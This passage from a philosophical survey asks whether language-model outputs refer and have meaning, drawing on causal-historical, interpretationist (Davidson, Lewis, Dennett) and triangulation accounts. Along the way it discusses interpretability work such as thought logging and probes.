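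Stone and Stojnić hold that, as with the contestant's "rats", which word has been produced depends on which stored item the system selected and where that item came from. They argue that models acquire such items in training. To predict "serve" or "fault" after some uses of "racket" and "din" or "banging" near others, a model has to develop different activations for the two kinds of use, and each set of activations traces back to a different word in the training texts. The model needn't take part in human conventions to do this, just as a chess program makes moves in chess without intending to follow the rules.

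### What carries the reference across

Koch proposes that a new user of a name needs some mechanism that keeps their use of it continuous with earlier use. In people this mechanism is usually an intention. He argues that in a language model it is the engineers' design, which makes the model go on using words "in just the same way" as in its training texts.

Green objects that "just the same way" is false. Models learn from the statistical distribution of words, which doesn't seem to be how children learn. A text may record someone looking at a beach ball and calling it red, which a model without perception can't do. Other texts record apologies and warnings, and Koch doesn't claim that a model can give these. These differences are real, but Koch's conclusion requires only that the words still refer to the same things. A blind woman can't see that a beach ball is red, but she still refers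 to the colour when she says "red".

Green's other objection is harder to answer. Nobody introduced "every", "not" or "might" by pointing at something and naming it, so an account based on such baptisms doesn't explain how words like these get their meaning in a model's sentences.

Wheeler doubts that there is any chain to continue. He compares a model's training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it makes no difference that Kant was expressing thoughts. For support he cites ChatGPT's description of its own training as prediction from statistical patterns. Koch could accept that description and still claim that this mechanism preserves reference. The comparison also leaves out that a model, unlike a count, produces the names again, and that it tends to put "Peano" where it does because people writing about Peano put it in similar places.

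Wheeler instead argues that a model's outputs get their meaning from its designers' intentions. He and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and each gets automated messages from their bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, yet each message refers to one of them, because the bank and its customers set up the system to do this. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT's outputs have meaning in the same way, because engineers successfully designed it to use human writing to give true and relevant answers. If a duplicate of ChatGPT came about by accident, without any training on human text, its outputs would be neither true nor false on this view.

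*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) raises a difficulty for appeals to design. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text. The accidental duplicate doesn't support Wheeler's view over Koch's either, because it lacks both a designer and a history of training.

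Green relies on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a *phatic act*, which is uttering words as words of a certain language, in a way that is sensitive to its grammar. Someone who knows that the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" consists of a noun and a verb, but not what it means, can perform a phatic act by saying it, and the sentence he utters still means that the dog barks. Dust that settles into the shape of that sentence contains no words, because grammar had no part in producing it. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words, including words like "not", carry their usual meanings.

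But grammar alone can't determine what those meanings are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language, English\*, that has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. A model could be equally sensitive to the grammar of both, so something else has to make its outputs English rather than English\*. The obvious candidate is its training on English texts. Green's account therefore seems to need some of the history he hoped to avoid.

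### Consumers of public language

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks many philosophers have applied the wrong sort of theory to models. They ask whether a model's internal states meet the conditions for having content, when the question is whether its sentences have meaning. Theories of public language often require less of a speaker, because the speaker is using a language that already exists. People may have needed intentions to set up its conventions without needing them every time they follow those conventions.

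One such theory comes from Gareth Evans, who distinguished the *producers* of a naming practice from its *consumers*. Producers deal with the named thing and can recognise it, so they can add to the community's information about it. Consumers use the name by drawing on that information, some of which may be false. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that models are consumers of every name they use. Models depend on people who have encountered the things named, but so does anyone who talks about Aristotle, and consumers refer to him in the full sense.

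Grindrod cites two kinds of evidence that models have taken in the relevant information. They answer questions flexibly, and in experiments, models such as BERT and GPT-2 could classify names by the kind of thing they stand for. In "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", this means identifying Barbara as a person, the UK as a place and the NHS as an organisation.

Evans also required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to determine which practice the speaker is using when two people share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later conversation might determine the practice instead. This substantially changes Evans's theory, so someone who accepts the original need not accept Grindrod's conclusion about models.

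The other theory, Ruth Millikan's, relies even less on speakers' mental states. According to Millikan, people keep reproducing a word because it has served both speakers and hearers, and that history gives the word its function. A use of the word belongs to this lineage if the function helps explain why someone or something reproduced it. The word's past usefulness plays no part in explaining the ants' trail, but Grindrod argues that it helps explain a model's output, because training makes the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people used the word. He concedes that this explanation involves a massive analysis of past usage, which is not how people come to reproduce words. The function belongs to the word, and whether training gives functions to a model's own states is a separate question.

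### How a new sentence can have inherited meaning

The history of each word isn't enough to give a sentence meaning. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a page of a Shakespeare biography blowing into a faulty photocopier. "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody intended to make a copy. They call this *derivative* meaning, as opposed to the basic meaning of words that come directly from a being with beliefs, desires and intentions. They ask whether derivative meaning could be the only kind a model's text has. The difficulty is that models write sentences that nobody has written before.

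They first consider a program that copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word keeps its meaning, as it would in a photocopy, but if the program prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together by chance. They then imagine a program that takes an existing sentence and swaps in another name, giving "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is meaningful, though false, even if nobody has ever written it. The program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence, so that structure helps to explain the result.

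Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models preserve a more general property, *intelligibility*. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Models mostly produce intelligible text when trained on it, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. On this account, we would have reason to doubt that a model's outputs have meaning if it regularly answered questions about Shakespeare with gibberish, but not if it got his birthday wrong.

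### What the training record can show

If one model were trained on English and another on English\*, a language with identical texts but different referents, no behavioural test or probe could tell the models apart. On the causal-historical account, their words would still refer to different things, as "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth, because different people wrote the training texts and were talking about different things.

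If history fixes reference, testing a model on facts about Peano is largely irrelevant to whether it refers to him. The model may be in Luke's position if it gets them all wrong, and it might get them all right despite having been trained on a language in which "Peano" names somebody else. Researchers would do better to check that the name occurs in the training data and that the model's use of it depends on those occurrences. This is hardly worth checking for a well-known name, since nobody doubts that web pages about Peano trace back to him. The remaining disagreement is over whether such a link is enough for reference, and the evidence on that question comes from cases like Luke and the aardvark.

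A model's internal states matter more when words with the same spelling have different histories of use. In training data, "Aristotle" names both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. Green suggests that the surrounding text will often show which man an output refers to, but that sometimes there will be no fact of the matter. Stone and Stojnić would look at which of the two names the model selected.

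Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models can inherit reference but argues that history alone doesn't explain how a model selects among the things associated with a name, such as Paris, France and Paris, Texas. He treats the discovery of activations corresponding to particular people or places as indirect evidence of how models do it. Probing these activations could show which Paris a model's answer concerns, but not that either name's chain of use leads back to a city, because the same activations would occur in a model whose training texts had a different history.

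### Names with no history

Behaviour matters again when a model invents a name. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them without revealing their identity. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no training text used it for him.

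They also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. The model can't have inherited even the things it names, since the picture didn't exist until the model drew it. The *novel reference problem* is that, if all of a model's meaning is inherited, it is hard to see where names like these get their meaning.

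Lederman and Mahowald look for human intentions that might supply the reference, and find each unsatisfactory:

- **Raters' intentions.** Post-training on human ratings brings people's goals to bear on a model. But models without it produce apparently meaningful text too, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that they could invent names well enough.
- **Designers' intentions.** A precise thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker intended every reading to stand for a temperature. For language models this runs into the case of the two teams.
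- **The user's intentions.** Whoever wrote the prompt may have intended the new name to refer to whomever the text described. But if a random process happened to generate the same prompt, the name would seem to refer just as well.
- **The reader's intentions.** Perhaps a name refers to whatever a reader can gain knowledge about by interpreting it. But imagine a frog that evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain. We could learn about the weather from it, and the croak still wouldn't be an English word.

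If models have intentions, novel reference is no longer a problem, because a model could introduce a name as Kripke thought people do, by intending to use it for something. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count novel reference as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least for interpretationists, who hold that a system has such states if they explain its behaviour well. This evidence is only as strong as the judgement that the new name "Marion Starlight" refers to somebody. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the view that it doesn't, but that most of a model's text still has inherited meaning. On that view, "Robespierre was executed" would be true when a model printed it, while "Marion Starlight was executed" would be neither true nor false.

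Stone and Stojnić think the new names refer without anybody intending them to. On their view, the rules of language connect a new name to something in the situation that the words describe, whatever the speaker had in mind. If a friend plays the same game and gives the same description, but has muddled her history and means Paul Barras, they judge that her text is still about Robespierre. Similarly, if she draws a rooster and a frog and says "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant the names the other way round, Ted is still the rooster on their view.

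This works well for the drawing, where only one thing is a rooster. The Starlight description is less decisive because most of it also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. If the words could refer to either man, something about the model has to determine which one they refer to.

An experimenter could return to the same point in the conversation many times and ask where Starlight was born. If the model always answered Arras, where Robespierre was born, that would be decent evidence that it was using the name for him. If it sometimes answered Decize, Saint-Just's birthplace, the name probably did not yet refer to a definite person. With the drawing, the experimenter could ask the model to move Ted two spaces to the left and see whether the cockerel or the frog moves.

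## The view that meaning is what the best interpretation assigns

An experimenter who decides that "Marion Starlight" stands for Robespierre, because the model always says she was born in Arras, is choosing the reading that makes the model's answers true. Donald Davidson thought that we understand all speech in roughly this way. On his view, a sentence has the meaning assigned to it by the interpretation that makes the best sense of everything the speaker says and does. The interpreter doesn't have to identify the speaker's intentions first, because the interpretation assigns meanings, beliefs and intentions together.

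### Starting from what a speaker holds true

Davidson described the method in his 1973 paper "Radical Interpretation". The title is his term for working out what a subject means, believes and wants from evidence that presupposes none of these. An interpreter who arrives in Germany without knowing any German can't ask people what they believe, because she wouldn't understand the answers. But Davidson thought she could tell that somebody *holds a sentence true*, or accepts it as true, before she knew what the sentence meant.

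Her first piece of evidence might be that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and that it is raining near Kurt at the time. After many such observations, of Kurt and of others, she generalises that German speakers hold "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining near them. She then assumes that they are mostly right about something as plain as the weather. That takes her from what they hold true to what is true:

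"Es regnet", spoken by x at time t, is true if and only if it is raining near x at t.

This gives the truth condition of one sentence, and German has infinitely many. Davidson therefore wanted the interpreter to build a *theory of truth* for the whole language, a finite set of rules that yields a truth condition for every sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives a small sample. One rule is that "Schnee" means snow, another is that "x ist weiss" applies to a thing if and only if it is white, and a third specifies how to combine them. It follows that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. To find such rules, the interpreter first assumes that speakers reason consistently and looks for words that behave like "not", "and" and "every". Then she turns to sentences like "Es regnet", which people accept at some times and not at others. Finally,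 she interprets the sentences that speakers disagree about, or that they accept whatever is going on around them.

One objection is that a theory of truth is too crude to capture meaning. Because snow is white and grass is green, "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is true, but it doesn't give the meaning of the German sentence. Davidson replied that the interpreter tests her theory as a whole. To get this result, she would need a rule on which "Schnee" means grass, and that rule would wrongly make "Das ist Schnee" false when somebody said it while pointing at a snowdrift. He also wanted the results to hold as laws, so they must cover situations that never arise. If snow were black and grass still green, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false, but the condition about grass would wrongly count it as true.

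### Solving for belief and meaning together

Now suppose Kurt sees water streaming down his window and says "Es regnet", but the water is coming from a neighbour's garden hose. "Es regnet" may mean that it is raining, in which case Kurt has a false belief about the weather. Or it may mean that water is hitting the glass, in which case he has a true belief about the window. The interpreter could work out what Kurt meant if she knew what he believed, or the reverse, but she starts out knowing neither. Davidson called holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces", because whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes.

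The interpreter solves this problem by adopting the *principle of charity*, the rule that she should interpret the speaker as largely rational and right about the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she assumes both that the speaker's sentences fit together logically and that he believes what she would believe in his place. Davidson saw charity as a requirement of interpretation, not a kindness, because if she could find no consistent pattern in what the speaker accepted, there would be nothing to interpret.

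Charity doesn't require her to make every sentence true. Water from a hose looks like rain from where Kurt is sitting, so she would have made the same mistake. She can also look at what else he does. If he fetches an umbrella, and takes back "Es regnet" when he sees the neighbour with the hose, the rain reading makes better sense of him than the window reading, even though it gives him one more false belief.

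On this view, Kurt misrepresents the world if he holds true a sentence that is false on the best overall interpretation of him. An interpreter has much less evidence about the "zorp" machine. It only prints one word and never takes it back, so she has no reason to call the 3 dry-day printouts false reports of rain rather than true reports of a wet sensor.

### Lewis's version

The philosopher David Lewis replied to Davidson in 1974, in a paper also called "Radical Interpretation". He imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that Lewis's interpreter can use facts about Karl's brain as well as his behaviour, whereas Davidson's has only behaviour.

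Lewis proposed six constraints on the answer. We should interpret Karl as believing and wanting roughly what he ought to, given his evidence and training. His beliefs and desires should also give him good reasons for what he does. The meanings we assign should fit a practice of truthfulness, in which Karl tries to say what is true in his language and expects the same of others. Those meanings should follow from a finite and reasonably simple set of rules. Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. The beliefs we assign him should also be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

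The first of these, Lewis's version of charity, makes more allowance for ignorance than a rule that maximises true beliefs. Suppose a model's training texts end just before an election, and it keeps naming the old president as the current one. An interpreter trying to maximise true beliefs might decide that the model uses "current" to mean "as of the end of training". Under Lewis's rule, she can give "current" its usual meaning and say that the model has an out-of-date belief, since anyone with the same evidence would have it too.

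### What a model holds true

The method is difficult to apply to a language model from the first step, because it isn't obvious what would count as a model holding a sentence true. Printing the sentence isn't enough, since a model can print "The butler did it" at the end of a detective story without accepting anything about a butler.

We could ask the model whether a sentence is true and record whether it assents, which is close to what Davidson had in mind. But a model's answer can change with the wording of the question. Chalmers thinks that a model that stably gives the same wrong answer probably has a false belief. When the answer depends on the prompt, he suggests that the model makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where a person neither quite believes something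 nor quite fails to believe it.

The probabilities that a model computes for tokens don't track in any simple way which sentences it accepts as true. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of less than one in a million, even if it is true. An interpreter can do better by asking the model a question and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the model favours "yes" by three to one, and the interpreter might read this as a degree of belief of 0.75. But these probabilities still depend on what kind of text the model is continuing. If the question comes at the end of a flat-earther's pamphlet, a model that is good at prediction should favour the flat-earther's answer.

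An internal state might be a better guide to which sentences a model accepts. Suppose that some pattern of activations occurred whenever a model accepted a sentence, whether it was writing a novel or answering a question. Lewis's interpreter could use this pattern, though Davidson's couldn't. But researchers usually find such patterns by training a probe on sentences already sorted into true and false. Chalmers notes that this requires them to know the facts. They must also know what the sentences mean, since nobody can mark "Paris is in France" as true without assuming that it is about Paris and France. Such a probe may help somebody who already has an interpretation of the model, but a radical interpreter can't start from it and would need a way to find the state without labels.

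### What surrounds a model

The interpreter also needs to know what the subject is responding to. With Kurt this is easy, because she and Kurt can both see the rain. Davidson later made such shared responses a condition of having thoughts at all. Rain outside a data centre doesn't affect a text-only model's output, but a change in the prompt does. If the prompt describes people shaking out umbrellas in a café doorway, the model will probably accept "It is raining" as a description of the scene. An interpreter could take the model to be responding either to the weather in the story or to the word "umbrellas".

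Chalmers says it is tricky to tell whether a pure language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. He leans towards the latter, partly because models can represent at least the world's structure, and partly because they use natural language and arguably inherit its meanings. The second reason departs from radical interpretation, because an interpreter who may assume that the model's words are English words with their English meanings has most of her theory of truth before she observes anything.

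She does not need that assumption for models with cameras, sensors or software tools. If an experimenter pours a jug of water into a rain gauge that a model can read, the model might report rain. The experimenter then gives it a satellite picture of a cloudless sky, and it withdraws the report and suggests that somebody has tampered with the gauge. If "rain" meant only that the gauge was wet, the model would have had no reason to withdraw its report. The "zorp" machine had no second source to check its sensor against.

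### Which thing to interpret

The interpreter has to decide whose beliefs she is interpreting before she looks for a consistent set of them. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists four candidates that Chalmers has considered: the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual copy of it, and a single conversation thread.

The choice of subject affects how rational that subject looks. The same weights might answer as a geologist in one conversation and as a flat-earther in another. If the subject is the model, it believes both that the Earth is round and that it is flat, and an interpreter who expects consistency will struggle to make sense of it. If each conversation has its own subject, the interpreter has two consistent subjects, although each lasts only as long as its conversation.

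Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, rejects the abstract model as the subject because abstract things have no causal powers of their own. He assumes the subject is a physical copy of the model running on a server, but allows that there may be a case for a separate, short-lived subject in each chat. Hardware is an awkward choice because one machine may serve many users at once and a conversation can move between machines. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation.

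Even a single conversation can contain more than one set of apparent beliefs. If a user asks a model to write a debate between a geologist and a flat-earther, an interpreter could assign beliefs to each character, as readers do with characters in a novel. She could also look for a single subject who is making them disagree, as readers do with the novelist. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that comparisons with role play usually presuppose an agent who is playing the role, so calling a model's beliefs mere role play doesn't settle whether there is such a subject.

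The interpreter can test whether there is such an agent. She can interrupt the debate and say she needs the Earth's circumference for a school project. A subject that is only playing the flat-earther should drop the part and answer that it is about 40,000 kilometres. If it stays in character whatever she tries, she has less reason to treat the player as separate from the part.

### Logging a model's thoughts

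An interpreter of people never has the complete physical knowledge that Lewis imagined. Chalmers thinks we can come much closer with AI systems, and he proposes a version of Lewis's project called *computational interpretation*. The interpreter has to work out a system's *propositional attitudes* (states such as believing, wanting or intending that something is the case) from the computational facts about the system and any relevant facts about its environment. For a language model, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

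The practical goal is *thought logging*, a program that lists a system's attitudes as they change. In Chalmers's example, a chess system's log would record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with confidence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move. No log could be complete, because anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes active at the time, or only the most significant ones.

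A list of the concepts active in a model would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" would both appear on it whether the model was representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A list of propositions would not be enough either, because a model that represents a war as having started may believe this, want it or be supposing it for the sake of argument.

Chalmers reviewed the available methods in early 2025 and found that each supplied part of what a log needs. *Sparse auto-encoders*, which re-describe a model's activations as a short list of active features, are good at finding concepts. In one version of Anthropic's Claude, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model mentioned the bridge constantly when they amplified it. But such features mostly correspond to concepts, and a log needs whole propositions. Feng and colleagues came closer to these in 2024.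 They trained one probe to identify names, a second to identify countries, and a third to find which name the model had bound to which country. They could then read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only from a small set they had chosen beforehand.

Another method edits a model so that it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the edit changed more than one sentence. But when given "Rome has a tower called", the model doesn't name the Eiffel Tower. This matters to an interpreter in Davidson's tradition, because believing that the tower is in Rome involves being ready to use that belief whether the topic is the tower or Rome. The edit therefore seems to have produced something less than that belief.

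If externalism is right, computational facts alone will not determine everything that belongs in the log. A logger given only weights and activations would produce the same log for the English and English\* models, whose words have different referents. Chalmers offers three ways to handle this. The logger could receive facts about the environment as input, although it may be hard to say in advance which facts it needs. It could log only *narrow content*, the part of a state's content that depends solely on what is inside the system. Or it could use environmental facts when it has them and otherwise use descriptions, such as "the clear liquid around here" when it can't determine whether a thought is about H₂O or XYZ.

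The description is probably good enough to predict what a system will do next, because a system on Twin Earth would reach for the same glass. It may not be good enough to decide whether the system's sentences are true. "Water contains hydrogen" is true if "water" refers to H₂O, but if it refers to XYZ, the answer depends on what XYZ is made of.

### From one answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that we already have enough evidence to credit current systems with a full range of attitudes, and that we can get it without opening the model up. Their argument goes like this:

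1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. It also makes suggestions and corrects its mistakes.
2. Such abilities come with others. Whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, and actions come with intentions and goals.
3. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, and its sentences are meaningful.

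Most sceptics will reject the first premise and say that ChatGPT only seems to understand. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at detecting minds. We hardly ever take a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a mindless object, and they estimate our reliability at well above 99 per cent. They don't count ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, as a counterexample, because it didn't fool people for long. In one well-known transcript, a company vice-president who didn't know he was typing to ELIZA called the exchange ridiculous after four of its sentences.

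This record comes almost entirely from cases in which looking like a thinker and being one go together. Cappelen and Dever recognise the worry that we may be detecting people, and detecting minds only because people have them. If so, our success with neighbours and refrigerators is weak evidence about a machine that developers trained on human writing and then adjusted until people liked its replies.

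They also answer stories like Bender and Koller's octopus. Suppose we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. He may be innocent, but that bare possibility doesn't make it unreasonable to suspect him. Similarly, they argue, the possibility of a system that talks sensibly but understands nothing doesn't cancel the evidence that ChatGPT understands us.

That is right as far as it goes, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often innocent people end up in Jones's position. If we came across him on stage during a performance of *Macbeth*, the knife would tell us very little. In general, evidence multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by

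P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | not hypothesis).

If a system that understands is 100 times as likely to give sensible answers as one that doesn't, then seeing such answers raises the odds that a system understands from even to 100 to 1. If training on human text would produce the answers about as often whether or not the system understands, the odds barely change. So a sceptic needs a reason to think that a system could answer as well as ChatGPT does without understanding, and it isn't enough that such a system is conceivable.

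The second premise raises a different problem. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who accepts that Claude has correctly told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it. They object that this makes Claude's success a fluke and leaves Adam no basis for relying on it in future. But people rely on instruments that know nothing, including the "zorp" machine. Adam can't easily explain why Claude also correctly answers questions nobody has asked it before, and that is a better reason for crediting it with knowledge than its reliability alone.

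The links in the second premise can also be used in reverse, to argue from the absence of one mental state to the absence of others. Cappelen and Dever consider the objection that desires require pleasure and displeasure, which models can't feel. They doubt that desires do require these, but say that if so, we can conclude from the evidence that models have desires that they also feel pleasure. Somebody who is surer that models feel nothing will instead conclude that they have no desires, and eventually that ChatGPT doesn't really answer questions. Which way we should reason depends on whether we are more confident that the model understands us or that it feels nothing.

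Cappelen and Dever are less enthusiastic than Chalmers about looking inside models. They argue that finding a matching internal state is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding an attitude. If a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina. They do allow that internal findings, combined with further philosophical argument, might support conclusions about content. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* likewise argues that researchers who want to identify a model's beliefs and desires should start from its behaviour.

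### Many beliefs and one desire

Frankish arrives at a much shorter list of attitudes, even though he deliberately adopts the kind of theory most likely to favour language models. He calls a theory of belief *deep* if it requires particular internal states and *shallow* if it requires only the right pattern of responses. He uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's shallow theory. We can predict a system from its physics or from what its designers built it to do. We can also take the *intentional stance*, working out what the system ought to believe and want and predicting that it will act rationally. On Dennett's theory, the system really has those beliefs and desires if the intentional stance gives us a lot of predictive power that we couldn't feasibly get otherwise.

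Dennett added that we should never attribute more detail than we need for the predictions. A thermostat may count as having a very simple belief, but not the belief that the room is too hot, since it can't tell rooms from anything else. By this standard, an interpreter could attribute to the "zorp" machine at most the content that something is the case now and wasn't before.

Frankish tried the method on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). He asked where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was that day, and where Sally should go to see the town where Balzac, her favourite author, married. All the answers were consistent with a wedding in Berdychiv. Frankish argues that one could have predicted them only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married there. Although the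 model put the wedding in Paris in another trial, he concludes that models have millions of beliefs.

Taking the intentional stance towards a system means assigning it the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and Frankish can't see what need a language model would meet by informing or warning anyone. He therefore gives it a single basic desire, to play what he calls the *chat game*, which requires replies that are cooperative by human standards. Similarly, a chess computer wants to play chess, but not to enjoy itself or pass the time. On this view, when a model says that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, it believes this but isn't trying to inform us. Models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but almost no desires.

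Frankish's two reasons for this are that models have no needs and that further desires would add nothing to our predictions. The second reason is weaker for more recent systems. He accepts that the chat game might be enough to predict people too if we looked only at their words, and says that we credit people with more desires because their words belong to a much larger pattern of action. Systems that run code, search databases and act on the results now have a larger pattern of their own. If such a system is fixing a bug and the obvious repair fails, anyone who assumes that it wants the program to work can predict that it will try something else, and this has little to do with producing a cooperative reply. The first reason still applies, but it was never decisive for Frankish, since he gave the chess computer a desire although it needs nothing.

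Frankish also considers whether a model's beliefs are only about sentences. Perhaps it believes that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good thing to print, and believes nothing about Balzac. He suspects that both descriptions would yield the same predictions, and that on a shallow theory they are two ways of saying the same thing. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether the model's states are about Balzac or about strings of characters. Whether any evidence could decide between such readings is a separate dispute.

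### Evidence of attitudes, or all there is to having them

Cappelen and Dever argue from the same kind of behaviour as Frankish, but for a different sort of claim. They treat sensible conversation as strong *evidence* of beliefs and intentions, just as the knife is evidence of murder. On Dennett's theory, a system that we can interpret as having beliefs and intentions has everything it takes to be a believer. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne finds in Dennett and Davidson a "bold conjecture" that there is no gap between our best judgements about a subject's beliefs and desires and the truth about them. He illustrates it with an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human being who can discover exactly what you believe and want.

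The two claims have different implications if researchers discover that a model answers every question by looking it up in an enormous table. Cappelen and Dever could accept that the evidence had misled them. Somebody who holds the stronger claim has to say that the table has beliefs, or else explain why the interpretation was never the best one. The stronger claim does, however, give an account of what belief and meaning are. Even if Cappelen and Dever's argument shows that the model has attitudes, it leaves open what those attitudes consist in.

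DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that the stronger claim makes it too easy to count as having a mind. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner by saying that it wants a clean flat, but DeVita thinks this doesn't accurately describe what is happening inside it. An interpretivist would reply that the explanation was never meant to do that. DeVita's alternative is to describe models without psychological terms, by mapping how a query draws on a store of information to produce an output. DeVita's map of what we would ordinarily call knowledge has only these three parts, so it seems to fit a library's search engine as well as it fits Claude.

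For Dennett, whether a system has beliefs depends partly on whether we could feasibly predict it in some other way. This works well for ELIZA, because anyone who has read its short script can predict its replies without assuming that it wants anything. But it also seems to imply, strangely, that a language model would stop having beliefs if engineers learned to predict its answers directly from its weights, even though the model itself had not changed. Interpretivists can avoid this implication by following Chalmers, who holds that beliefs and goals can still explain why a system acted as it did, and capture patterns that a step-by-step calculation would miss, even when the calculation predicts better.

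In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers also tries to keep the advantages of the stronger claim without its commitments. A system has a *quasi-belief* that p if its behaviour is interpretable as believing that p, and Chalmers leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. Congdon finds this unsatisfying because ELIZA could then have a quasi-desire to know more about the person it is talking to, and the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel like one of degree. Shevlin, who is more comfortable with degrees, proposes that belief varies along several dimensions, so a model could have belief-like states that fall well short of a person's beliefs.

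If the question is only whether a model's states can be true or false, the difference between a quasi-belief and a belief may matter less than it seems. When ChatGPT said that Balzac was married in Paris, the best interpretation of that conversation may well have included a quasi-belief that he was married there, which would be false just as a belief would be.

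## The view that meaning requires interaction over shared objects

An interpreter who hears Kurt say "Es regnet" assumes that he is responding to the rain. She could instead say that he is responding to the drumming in his ears or the light on his retinas, since these come before his words just as regularly. In his later work, Davidson asked what makes the rain the right choice. He answered that she and Kurt both respond to the rain and to each other's responses, a three-way arrangement he called *triangulation*. In a passage James quotes in *Triangulating Triangulation*, Davidson insists that the two people's interaction gives the words their content, rather than passing on a meaning that already exists.

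Davidson uses triangulation to argue both that without a second creature there is no fact about which of its many causes a response is about, and that without one nobody could have the idea of being wrong. The arguments for these two conclusions have different weaknesses, and a language model might meet the requirements of one but not the other.

### Which cause a response is about

Davidson, in *The Second Person*, begins with a dog that salivates when a bell rings and a child who has learned to say "table" when she sees one. We say that the dog is responding to the bell, although it would also salivate if somebody stimulated the nerves in its ears with no bell ringing. The stimulation of the nerves even seems a better candidate for what the dog is responding to, because something can always interrupt the chain between bell and ear. By the same reasoning, the child seems to be responding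 to the stimulation of her eyes rather than to the table.

Davidson thinks we choose the bell and the table because we respond to bells and tables too. If we draw one line from the child back through the causes of her saying "table", and another from us back through the causes of our seeing a table, the lines meet at the table. What happens on the child's retina isn't on our line, so we don't count it as what she is responding to. Davidson stresses that if she had never interacted with anybody, there would be no fact about what she is responding to for us to find out.

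A second observer would help with the "zorp" machine. Suppose a neighbour looks out of her window and remarks on the rain on the days when the machine prints "zorp". The wet sensor causes the printouts but not her remarks, so what they have in common must lie further back, in the rain. (The triangle is still incomplete, because the machine doesn't respond to the neighbour.)

But they have the clouds in common as well as the rain, since the clouds caused the rain. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, makes this objection with the example of two people who watch the television news and exclaim at the same moment. The picture on the screen caused both exclamations, but so did the signal, the studio and the events in the report. Watching the pair every evening wouldn't single out one cause, because the whole chain is there every evening. A second creature therefore rules out causes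 at the near end of the chain, such as nerve endings, but not those further back.

Ludwig also asks what makes two causes, or two responses, count as the same. We find it natural to group tables together, but the child's responses also fit a stranger grouping that includes both tables and convincing pictures of tables. Davidson recognises this difficulty in *Externalisms* and tries to let the creatures themselves do the grouping. An onlooker watching one lioness stalk a gazelle may pick out the gazelle as her target only because it has caught his own eye. But if two lionesses are hunting together, he can look for whatever both are reacting to, and each lioness also watches how the other reacts.

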